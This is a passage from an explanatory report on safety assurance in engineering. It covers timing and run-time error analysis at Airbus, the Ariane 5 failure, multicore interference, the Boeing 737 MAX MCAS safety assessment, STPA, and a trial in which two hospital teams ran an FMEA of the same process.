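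The reviewer also has to trust the tool. Souyris and colleagues say the underlying theory is sound, but they could not formally assess the program that implements it. They planned to compare the tool's processor model with the manufacturer's manuals, check that the annotations could not produce an unsafe bound, and test whether recorded runs matched runs the tool's analysis allowed. Approval of such a tool under DO-178B rested on its service history and on tests. The evidence for the bound is therefore mainly structural, though it relies on a tool whose own evidence is partly behavioural.

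Airbus also designed its programs to be easy to analyse. In *WCET Computation of Safety-Critical Avionics Programs*, Souyris (2010) says that Airbus had moved its flight control software from measurement to static analysis since the A380. He adds that no technique is enough unless the hardware and software are as predictable as possible. For less critical programs that can tolerate an occasional delay, he accepts other ways of estimating execution time.

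### Proving that run-time errors cannot happen

Abstract interpretation can bound a program's stack memory as well as its running time, which matters in the later section on Toyota. Airbus also used it to look for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside an array or producing a number too large for its storage. Many of these errors void CompCert's guarantee.

Astrée, a tool developed by researchers in Paris, calculates a range for every variable at every point in a C program. It reports an alarm wherever the range includes a value that would cause an error. If it reports none, no run of the program can contain an error of the kinds it checks, provided the tool and its assumptions are correct. But an alarm may be false, because the range may include values that never occur.

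Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe using Astrée on an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. The first analysis produced 467 alarms. Adjusting the tool's general settings reduced them to 327, which the engineers then had to investigate.

Many of these came from one function that estimates values between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, and Astrée could not rule out a difference of zero. For example, in a table with the entries 0, 2, 5 and 9, the lower entry of a neighbouring pair is between 0 and 5, and the upper entry is between 2 and 9. If the tool keeps only these ranges, the difference could be anything from −3 to 9, which includes zero, even though the actual differences are 2, 3 and 4.

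The engineers removed the false alarms by adding an instruction that made Astrée analyse each position in the table separately. This also removed many alarms in code that used the function's results, leaving 11. One of these was correct, because the program stored 3,090,427,953 in a variable whose maximum was 2,147,483,647. Most compilers handle this as the programmer probably intended, but the C standard does not guarantee it. The engineers eventually removed the remaining false alarms.

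Souyris and Delmas decided against examining the 327 alarms by hand and marking each one "false", because such work is slow and people make mistakes. Every alarm also needs to be dealt with because Astrée assumes that the program stops when an error occurs, so one real error can hide another. If x is between 0 and 10 and the program calculates 1/x twice in a row, Astrée reports only the first division, because it assumes that a run which reaches the second cannot have x = 0.

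The method separates two kinds of human input. An instruction to analyse cases separately is a hint, and a bad one may leave the alarm in place but cannot hide an error. A statement about the outside world, such as the range of a sensor, is an assumption that the analysis must take as given. If the sensor's readings can fall outside that range, the proof does not cover the real aircraft.

Souyris and Delmas note that a program without run-time errors is not necessarily safe. But the errors that Astrée looks for can be disastrous. One alarm that Souyris and Delmas describe concerned a floating-point number that might be too large to convert to an integer. An unprotected conversion of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket.

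### Ariane 5's first flight

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket left its flight path and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its launch sequence. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movements in space. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one back-up, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on the older Ariane 4.

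The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight the value was too large, so the conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required.

The designers had chosen this response for random hardware faults, after which the back-up can take over. But this fault was systematic, and the back-up had already failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

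The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before launch and had no use during the flight. On Ariane 4, it continued for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting at least 45 minutes for a new alignment. The crew had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The innocuity check described earlier should have covered this function.

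### The variables left unprotected

The developers had examined every operation that could cause this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly because protection takes processor time and the project aimed to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity. They also reasoned that the three variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

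The first part of the Ariane 5 developers' work resembles an Astrée analysis that raised seven alarms. The developers dealt with four by changing the code and dismissed the other three by argument, a step that Souyris and Delmas tried to avoid. The inquiry board found no justification in the source code for dismissing the three. Several project partners had agreed to the decision, but there was so much documentation that the assumption behind it was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

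The conclusion was correct for Ariane 4. The board found that the horizontal bias could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of that rocket's flight, and that the margin was adequate. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder and followed a path on which horizontal speed built up five times as fast. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the bias is proportional to this speed and reaches 10,000 on Ariane 4. The limit of 32,767 is then more than three times the largest value. On Ariane 5 the bias would reach 50,000, which is above the limit.

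The board also found that the original designers had not fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off, so their conclusion, though true for Ariane 4, rested on incomplete grounds. The bound held only on certain trajectories, but this restriction was missing from the unit's specification, where later users would look for it. The partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. An engineer who compared the software with its specification would therefore have found nothing wrong.

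A static analyser might have helped, but only if someone gave it the right range for the horizontal speed. Without a range, it would probably have reported an alarm at the conversion. It would have reported an error with Ariane 5's range but not with Ariane 4's. The main benefit would have been that engineers had to record the range in a file, where a reviewer could compare it with the new rocket's trajectory.

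Testing could also have exposed the mistake. The supplier could have placed the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight, but nobody ran this test. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified and partly because the simulated signals would not be precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on qualification of the unit alone or on its record with Ariane 4. After the failed flight, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

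Evidence from one system can support another only if someone lists its assumptions and rechecks each one. The Ariane 4 flights were good evidence about the unit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but more of them would have added no evidence about Ariane 5. The board recommended that reviewers look for implicit assumptions about the values in the software, and that the documents justifying decisions receive the same attention as the code. It also wanted outside reviewers to judge the substance of arguments instead of only checking that someone had done the verification.

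### Bounds built into hardware

Some bounds do not depend on software. The force of a hydraulic actuator, for example, is roughly the fluid pressure times the area of the piston. If a relief valve keeps the pressure below 20 million pascals and the piston has an area of 10 square centimetres, the actuator cannot push with more than about 20,000 newtons, whatever the computer commands. An engineer can check this by reading the drawings and testing the valve. The valve may still stick, but that is a random fault.

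Such a limit makes the machine safe only if every action it allows is harmless. Ariane 5's nozzles had a limited range of movement, but at that speed swivelling them fully was enough to destroy the rocket. A tighter limit would have left the rocket less able to correct for a strong gust of wind. Designers often face this conflict, because an actuator may need enough force to cause an accident in order to prevent one.

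### Where multicore processors leave timing bounds

The Airbus calculations assumed that only one program used the processor at a time. Most new processors have several cores, which can run different programs at once while sharing memory and often a cache. The time a task takes then depends on what the other cores are doing as well as on its own history.

Main memory consists of banks that can work in parallel, but each bank handles only one request at a time. In the worst case, all requests go to different rows of the same bank, which can then deliver only 64 bytes about every 60 nanoseconds, or roughly 1 gigabyte per second. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems* (Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements close to this rate on four computers. The fastest had a peak rate of 204.8 gigabytes per second, about two hundred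 times its guaranteed rate.

They then ran a program on one core while three other cores deliberately sent requests to a single bank. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, the program took up to 88 times as long as it did alone. The attack was artificial and the program did little except read memory, so ordinary software would cause much less delay. But unless somebody can rule out the worst case, a sound bound has to include it, and a task that takes 1 millisecond alone would need an allowance of 88 milliseconds.

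Less extreme interference can also make a program miss its deadline. In *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) ran a matrix calculation with a 30-millisecond deadline. It met every deadline when it ran alone, but missed about half when a memory-heavy program was also running. The paper is inconsistent about whether the two programs ran on separate cores or shared one, so sharing a core may have caused some of the delay.

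When a monitoring program paused the memory-heavy program, all 100 runs met the deadline. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a miss show only that the miss rate is probably below 3%. The monitor also checked just once every 50 milliseconds, which is longer than the deadline, so the design does not guarantee that the monitor will act in time. Khelassi and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

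The FAA's guidance for these processors, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), asks developers of the more critical software to find the "interference channels", the shared parts through which one program can affect another, and show that they have dealt with them. Developers may calculate each program's WCET separately if they prove that no program can take more than its share of time or resources, whatever the other cores are doing. They may also calculate a single program's WCET separately if they show that they have controlled the interference affecting it. Otherwise, they must determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by testing the real processor with all the software running.

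This last requirement gives behavioural evidence a larger role than it had in Airbus's single-core analysis. The FAA prefers tests on the real processor to simulations because the mechanisms that share out memory are proprietary, and a simulation may not represent them correctly. The test results apply only to the programs that were running at the time. If an airline later installs a different program on a neighbouring core, the first program's timing evidence may no longer hold, even though its code has not changed. Ariane had the same problem, except that the trajectory changed instead of the neighbouring software.

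Researchers are trying to recover calculated bounds. One approach counts how often the other cores can interfere. In the earlier example, suppose a program on another core can push the table entry out of a shared cache at most twice. The loop then has at most three misses, including the first, and the bound is 40 + 320 + 90 = 450 cycles instead of 840. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much more general version of this idea. Compared with earlier methods, its method reduced the estimated cache interference by 52% on average, but the WCET bounds by only about 9%. It does not cover the queues at the memory banks.

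Another approach is to restrict what the software may do. In *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada*, Ruiz describes a system from his employer, AdaCore, that keeps each task on one core. When several cores need the same data, they take turns in the order of their requests. With n cores and a longest turn of C, a core waits at most (n − 1) × C, so with four cores and turns of up to 10 microseconds, the wait is at most 30 microseconds. A second reviewer can easily check this bound. The restrictions do not remove the delays inside the hardware, many of which Ruiz says software cannot directly control.

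Hardware can limit those delays. Sullivan and colleagues designed a circuit that counts each core's requests to each memory bank and blocks further requests once the core has used up its allowance. In a simulation, the circuit cut the slowdown that other cores caused in a program from a factor of about 6.2 to between 1.1 and 1.13. The limit on traffic holds whatever the other programs do, but the researchers found a suitable allowance by trial, so they measured the remaining slowdown without proving a bound on it.

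Aviation has been slow to adopt multicore processors. *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap between their introduction and their use in aircraft at about 20 years, and reports that British defence regulators still treat safety-critical uses as "novel". It also points out that the European guidance, which matches the FAA's, specifies what a developer must show but not how. Two assessors could therefore agree that a developer must control interference but disagree about whether a particular set of tests is enough.

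## Failure analysis: the Boeing 737 MAX

Proofs and timing bounds help engineers find design mistakes, but engineers also have to show that the machine stays safe when parts break. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a single faulty sensor caused automatic flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had given unwanted nose-down commands from this software the second-lowest of four severity ratings, so it did not have to do the more detailed analyses that trace a failure to its causes.

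The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the airplane stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When the angle was high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots can also turn the stabilizer, which they call trimming, using electric switches on the control wheel.

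### How failure analysis works

Engineers usually begin with a functional hazard assessment, a method from civil aviation that the industry guideline ARP4761 set out in 1996. They list what each system does, ask what would happen if it failed to do this or did it at the wrong time, and rate how serious the result would be. The rating determines the highest acceptable failure rate, which is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for "major", 10⁻⁷ for "hazardous" and 10⁻⁹ for "catastrophic".

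In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace how each failure affects the system. The US military published an early procedure for it in 1949. Here is an example for one angle-of-attack sensor, assuming that MCAS reads only that sensor.

| Failure | Effect on the reading | Effect on the airplane | How the failure could be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
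| Stuck | Stays the same when the real angle changes | MCAS may act when it should not, or not act when it should | The other sensor gives a different reading in some manoeuvres |
| Biased | Always 20° too high | MCAS pushes the nose down in normal flight, with a false stall warning and wrong speed and altitude readings | The other sensor always gives a different reading |
| No signal | Missing | MCAS does not act | The computer detects the missing signal |

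A dead sensor is probably the least dangerous of these, because the computer can easily detect it. A biased sensor still gives plausible readings, so somebody has to compare them with another source to detect the error.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a dangerous event back to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. For MCAS, the dangerous event is unwanted nose-down trim, and it happens if any of these is true:

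- The angle-of-attack reading that MCAS uses is falsely high.
- The flight control computer sends a wrong command.
- The trim motor runs without a command.

An OR gate joins these branches because any one of them is enough to cause the event above them. Analysts add the branches' probabilities if those probabilities are small. If MCAS required two sensors to agree, the first branch would need an AND gate, because both sensors would have to read falsely high. Analysts can multiply the probabilities at an AND gate only if the failures are independent.

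### Why independence matters so much

Suppose a sensor reads falsely high once in 100,000 hours.

| Design | Calculation | Chance per hour of a false reading reaching MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two independent sensors | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two sensors, with 1% of failures sharing a cause | (0.01 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² | About 1 in 10 million |

If just 1% of failures have a shared cause, the result is a thousand times worse. Nearly all of the last figure comes from these shared failures, which contribute 10⁻⁷, while separate failures in the same hour contribute about 10⁻¹⁰. Making each sensor ten times more reliable would reduce the independent figure by a factor of 100, but the realistic one by only a factor of ten.

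The fraction of sensor failures that are shared would have to be less than about 0.009% for the probability to fall below one in a billion. Engineers cannot establish such a small fraction by testing. By the rule of three, they would need to observe about 33,000 sensor failures, none of them shared, which would take 3.3 billion hours of operation. The case for independence therefore has to rest on the design, such as separate power supplies or different makes of sensor, and on how people maintain the parts.

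A sensor on the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018 probably had a common-cause failure. Each sensor contains two resolvers, which convert the angle of a small vane into electrical signals. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found that both were wrong by about 21°. In its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), KNKT concluded that the most likely explanation was a mistake at the company that repaired the sensor. The company's test equipment had a switch that could bias both resolvers if a technician left it in the wrong position, and the final test would not have detected the error if the switch was still in that position. The second resolver and the final test therefore gave little protection against this mistake.

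### How Boeing rated an MCAS failure

In late 2012 Boeing used a flight simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. MCAS could then turn the stabilizer by at most 0.6° each time. Boeing also considered a movement lasting three seconds, and rated both failures as major in normal flight.

Whether a failure is major or hazardous depends partly on how the pilots respond. Under the current definitions in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a major failure may significantly increase the crew's workload. A failure is hazardous if the workload is so high that the crew "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely". Boeing therefore had to predict the pilots' response before it could choose a rating.

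Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength, that they would immediately trim away any extra force on the control column, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later examined these four assumptions. According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds.

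According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not get the false stall warning or the speed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor would also cause. This made the problem easier to recognise than it was on the accident flights.

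Because Boeing had rated the failure as major, it did not have to analyse the failure with an FMEA or a fault tree, and it made no fault tree specifically for unwanted MCAS action. The rating also allowed Boeing to let MCAS depend on one sensor. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, using the sensor on its own side.

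Boeing analysed cases in which both sides of the airplane had wrong air data, or in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed and the other then gave a false reading. It treated these as combinations of independent failures and calculated that they were extremely improbable. But one false reading was enough to cause unwanted MCAS action, so a fault tree for MCAS would have an OR gate where Boeing's calculation used an AND gate.

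The sensor's failure rate was low enough for the rating Boeing had chosen. KNKT reports that over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 activations of the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall. Most came from angle-of-attack failures. The rate is about one activation per ten million hours, which is far below the limit for a major failure, roughly at the limit for a hazardous one, and about 100 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

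KNKT also calculated a failure rate from the MAX fleet alone, assuming one failure in 500,000 flight hours with two sensors per aircraft, or one per million sensor hours. But a single failure is compatible with true rates more than a hundred times apart, so this is weak evidence that the sensor was worse than its earlier record. The severity rating mattered much more than the exact failure rate.

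### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing expanded MCAS to improve handling near a stall at low speed. Each time it activated, MCAS could now move the stabilizer by up to 2.5° at low speed, while the limit at high speed remained 0.65°.

KNKT's figures imply that MCAS turned the stabilizer at about 0.27° per second. The original 0.6° movement took about two seconds, so it would end before the pilot was expected to respond, at three seconds. A 2.5° movement took more than nine seconds, so it could continue for another six seconds after that unless the pilot interrupted it.

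MCAS could also activate more than once. If the pilot used the electric trim and the angle-of-attack reading was still high, MCAS would activate again five seconds later. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2° in the nose-down direction. Reaching that limit would take seven uncorrected activations at 0.6° each, but only two at 2.5° each.

If the pilot only partially corrected each MCAS movement, the stabilizer could still reach its limit, but later. Suppose MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5° nose-down and the pilot then trims back 2°. Each cycle adds 0.5°, so after four cycles the stabilizer is 2° nose-down, and the fifth activation takes it to the limit. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation but considered it no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilot would correct each movement fully.

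Boeing reviewed the hazard rating after the expansion and left it unchanged. Boeing told investigators that pilots had tried the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it as minor, and that the high-speed case was more severe. KNKT's report records this account, but its analysis states that Boeing simulated the high-speed limit of 0.6° and never the low-speed limit of 2.5°. The test records should show which account is correct, but they could not show whether a pilot who expected the failure was a good substitute for one who did not.

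Boeing also did not update the safety assessment for the stabilizer system. It briefed the FAA's flight test staff on the larger movement and gave the agency an updated description of the system. But KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change, because the safety assessment omitted it. In the month it expanded MCAS, Boeing began discussing with the FAA a proposal to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which the FAA accepted.

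### What the pilots did

On the Lion Air accident flight, the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds after MCAS first activated, but this did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted electric nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this feature while MCAS was active so that MCAS could work. The stabilizer moved for ten seconds before the captain used the electric trim. The second time, the captain used it after eight seconds.

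MCAS activated more than 20 times during the last six minutes of the flight. The captain kept control by repeatedly trimming the nose up, then handed control to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the regulations allow for short periods, and the crew could no longer hold the airplane level.

A different crew had the same fault on the previous flight and landed safely. They switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches and adjusted the stabilizer by hand. This partly supports Boeing's view that pilots could manage the failure with existing procedures. But it took them 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations to find the solution. KNKT also points out that they needed the cutout switches, which Boeing had described as available but not required.

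After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add details of the fault to the flight manual and to tell pilots to use these switches, but the procedure was still not a dependable defence. The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 used the switches, yet the airplane remained badly out of trim. The data show electric trim commands again later in the flight, which suggests that somebody had switched the system back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

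### Three accounts of the assessment

Boeing argued that it had followed accepted practice. It told the NTSB that it used the same four assumptions for all its models, and the NTSB agreed that the assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. Boeing also argued that pilots would notice the trim wheel moving, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and that they could return to level flight using the column alone. It saw no need to describe MCAS in the manual because the system worked automatically and pilots already knew the procedure they would need if it failed.

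Boeing also had some evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. The record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing lists a slide labeled "10 seconds catastrophic", drawn from a Boeing document of June 2018, four months before the first crash. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also discusses this scenario. The assessors knew, or could have known, that the major rating depended heavily on response time.

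The FAA's part in the assessment is harder to judge because it had delegated some of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. In 2019 it invited experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to join its own staff in reviewing the certification. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes their conclusion that the agency had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently assess Boeing's proposed work on it. The reviewers added that delegation does not in itself make an airplane unsafe if the FAA is sufficiently involved. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports their finding that no certification document submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

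The FAA later treated the design itself as unsafe. The first two safety issues in its *737 RTS Summary* (2022) are the use of a single sensor and the reset that allowed repeated commands.

KNKT and the NTSB both concluded that the pilots had not responded as assumed. The NTSB blamed the failure to consider several alerts at once, and said it was not analysing the pilots' actions. KNKT also criticised the sensor repair, the airline's maintenance and the way the Lion Air crew worked together. These problems help explain why the accident happened on that flight, but they do not justify a design in which one faulty sensor could lead to it.

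KNKT argues that an FMEA would have identified the dependence on a single sensor. It very likely would have, but the design might not have changed. An analyst who assumed that pilots would correct the nose-down movement within three seconds could have rated a biased sensor as "major", and the rules would have allowed the design. Listing all the effects of a biased sensor in one row of the table might have helped more, because somebody would then have seen that the stall warning, the conflicting speed readings and the nose-down movement arrive together.

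### What an outside reviewer could have checked

| Question | What the documents could show |
|---|---|
| How many sensors does MCAS use? | One, according to the system design |
| How far can it turn the stabilizer? | 2.5°, but the older safety assessment had 0.6° |
| Can it act again after the pilot trims? | Yes, according to its control logic |
| Did the simulator tests include the other alerts? | No, according to the test method |
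| How often does a sensor fail? | A rough rate, from service records |
| Will an ordinary crew recognise the failure and trim fully in time? | Only that Boeing assumed so |
| Is the failure major or hazardous? | Depends on the answer about the crew |

A reviewer with the current documents could have answered the first four questions without relying on Boeing's judgement. The FAA's flight control specialists may not have had those documents, so in practice they may have had to rely on it. The assumption about crews was written down, so a reviewer could have challenged it, but finding out whether it was true required an experiment with ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was about to fail.

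Such experiments are difficult to do well, and the guidance did not tell manufacturers how to allow for several alerts at once. The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, which found that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. KNKT notes that analysts leave human error out of the probability calculation, even though they often rely on the crew to limit the effects of a failure. In effect, the calculation assumes that the crew will always respond correctly.

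Suppose a sensor fails once in ten million hours, and the plane crashes if the crew doesn't respond correctly. If one crew in ten fails, the chance of a crash is one in 100 million per hour, ten times the limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. Meeting that limit would require 99% of crews to succeed. Two of the three flights with this fault crashed, which is far too small a sample to estimate the success rate but is hard to reconcile with 99%.

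### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the HETE-2 study, argues that failure analysis wrongly focuses on broken parts, because accidents in complex systems often happen when every component does what its designers specified but the components interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that many of the worst recent failures, including MCAS, either happened this way or began with a component fault that such interactions made much worse.

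The MAX crashes fit this combined description better than the pure one. The sensor was faulty, at least on the Lion Air flight. But the software responded to the reading as specified, the motor followed the software's commands, and pulling the column back no longer stopped the trim because Boeing had designed it that way.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what might cause that. Applying these questions to MCAS could produce this table.

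| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | MCAS does not lower the nose near a stall |
| Given when it causes harm | MCAS lowers the nose in a normal climb |
| Given at the wrong time | MCAS acts again before the pilot has finished correcting |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The pilot stops trimming before the stabilizer is back in position |

The last row is useful because it applies the same questions to the pilot as to the software. An analyst who asks why a pilot might stop too soon could find that the pilot doesn't know that MCAS exists or that it will start again in five seconds. The analyst would then examine the manual and the training as well as the code. An analysis of the equipment alone would probably miss this.

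Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. This is some evidence that STPA finds new hazards, but a new method applied to an old system will often find something, so it does not show that STPA is better than spending the same effort on another method. In the MCAS example, it is also much easier to write the right row after the accident.

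The rules seem to have required more than failure analysis alone. The US regulation in force when Boeing certified the MAX required the analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive and the action they would have to take, and called for tests where necessary. A defender of failure analysis can therefore argue that Boeing applied the existing process too narrowly. That argument is weaker as a defence of the usual practice, because the FAA accepted an assessment that left out most of those warnings.

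STPA also cannot replace the calculations. It does not produce a failure rate, so it cannot show that a pair of sensors meets a limit of one in a billion. Two teams using STPA may also draw different diagrams or think of different scenarios, a problem shared by FMEA. STPA and fault tree analysis work best together, because analysts can use STPA to find events that belong in the fault tree, then use the tree to determine which of them are too frequent.

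### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. A senior FAA official testified that the system cannot operate if their readings differ by 5.5° or more, and that it can normally act only once (Air101, 2019). The readings differed by about 20° on the Lion Air flight and by 59° on the Ethiopian flight, so the comparison would have blocked MCAS on both.

The comparison would not detect two sensors that were wrong by the same amount. If a repair shop gave both the same bias, their readings would match and MCAS could still act. This is the shared failure from the earlier calculation, and the new design reduces its effect by limiting MCAS to a single action. The comparison also means that if one sensor fails, the pilots lose MCAS when they might need it, so engineers had to show that the airplane was safe without it.

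This time the analysis covered the whole MCAS function. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes how Boeing gave independent specialists fault trees for MCAS and an integrated safety assessment to review. The *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* explains that another regulator examined the entire flight control system because it was concerned that checking MCAS alone would not be enough.

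### Changes to the rules

Boeing had certified the MAX as a new version of an airplane first approved in 1967, so it had to reassess only the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The international Joint Authorities Technical Review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), recommended that manufacturers assess each change in relation to the whole airplane, including its crew. It also recommended removing hazards through design where possible and relying less on pilots. The Ariane 5 failure had shown a similar danger in carrying old assumptions over to a new vehicle.

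In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs and to report later changes to that information. These requirements directly address the problem of the outdated MCAS assessment.

The FAA's rule on safety assessments, which took effect in September 2024, explicitly requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure. This principle was previously in the FAA's guidance. The rule also requires the airplane to inform the crew of unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and designers to minimise crew errors that could create further hazards.

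Much of the new rule concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a catastrophe requires two failures and one can stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding further protection is impractical. The combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000, so a part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need an inspection at least every 100 hours. Once a hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Together these two limits allow 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the manufacturer must do better to meet the overall limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

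These changes would not necessarily have stopped the original MCAS. The ban on single failures applies only to those with catastrophic effects. If Boeing had still rated unwanted MCAS action as major, it would only have had to show that such action was remote, and the sensor's service record supported that. The rule is a response to NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and does not list those made after the MAX crashes. It aligns most of the American requirements with European ones that had been in force since 2020.

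One of the 2014 recommendations is nevertheless relevant, because the FAA responded to it with the guidance mentioned earlier on justifying assumptions. A manufacturer following that guidance would have to justify expecting pilots to respond in three seconds. In 2019 the NTSB went further, recommending that the FAA work with specialists in human behaviour to develop methods for testing such assumptions.

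The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) also extended the agency's requirements for safety management systems to companies that hold certificates to manufacture aircraft. These systems are formal processes by which an organisation finds and controls risks. They could help a test pilot's warning reach the people who set the severity rating, but only if the company acts on it.

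## The same analysis done twice: trials with independent teams

Boeing rated an MCAS failure as "major" because it expected pilots to respond quickly. Another team with the same documents might have chosen a different rating. In the portability test described in the first section, separate teams analyse the same system, which can show how much the result depends on the analysts. Researchers have run this test on a hospital procedure, a chemical plant and a reactor protection system.

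### Two hospital teams

Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber, pharmacy researchers in London, recruited two teams from hospitals in the same National Health Service trust. Each team carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys or hearing, so staff measure the level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose.

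Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse, and met four times for 90 minutes. None of the members had taken part in an FMEA before. The organisers gave both teams the same starting and finishing points, ground rules and scoring scales.

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) gives the full results. The teams drew similar maps of the process, with eight main steps in one and ten in the other. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team found about a third of the failures on the other's list. Shebl reports the overlap as 17% of the 100 entries, which understates it, because two identical lists would score only 50%.

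The teams also gave each failure a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, with higher numbers for failures that need more urgent attention. They did not agree on the number for any of the 17 shared failures.

| Failure | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Nurse not told about a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Dose given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
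| Doctor does not see the test results | 168 | 280 |

Team 2's numbers added up to 11,585 and team 1's to 3,589. The teams also ranked the failures differently, which stricter scoring by team 2 would not explain. Ranking the 17 shared failures by their published numbers gives a correlation of only about 0.4 between the teams. No failure was among the five most urgent for both teams. Team 1's five included unclear changes to drug charts and unchecked kidney function, while team 2's included late doses and drugs given at the wrong rate.

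A hospital that acted on every failure scoring 168 or more would have addressed three problems using team 1's scores and 34 using team 2's. With a threshold of 200, team 1's scores would have led to no action. The teams made 65 recommendations between them, nine of which both teams made, such as training staff and introducing electronic prescribing.

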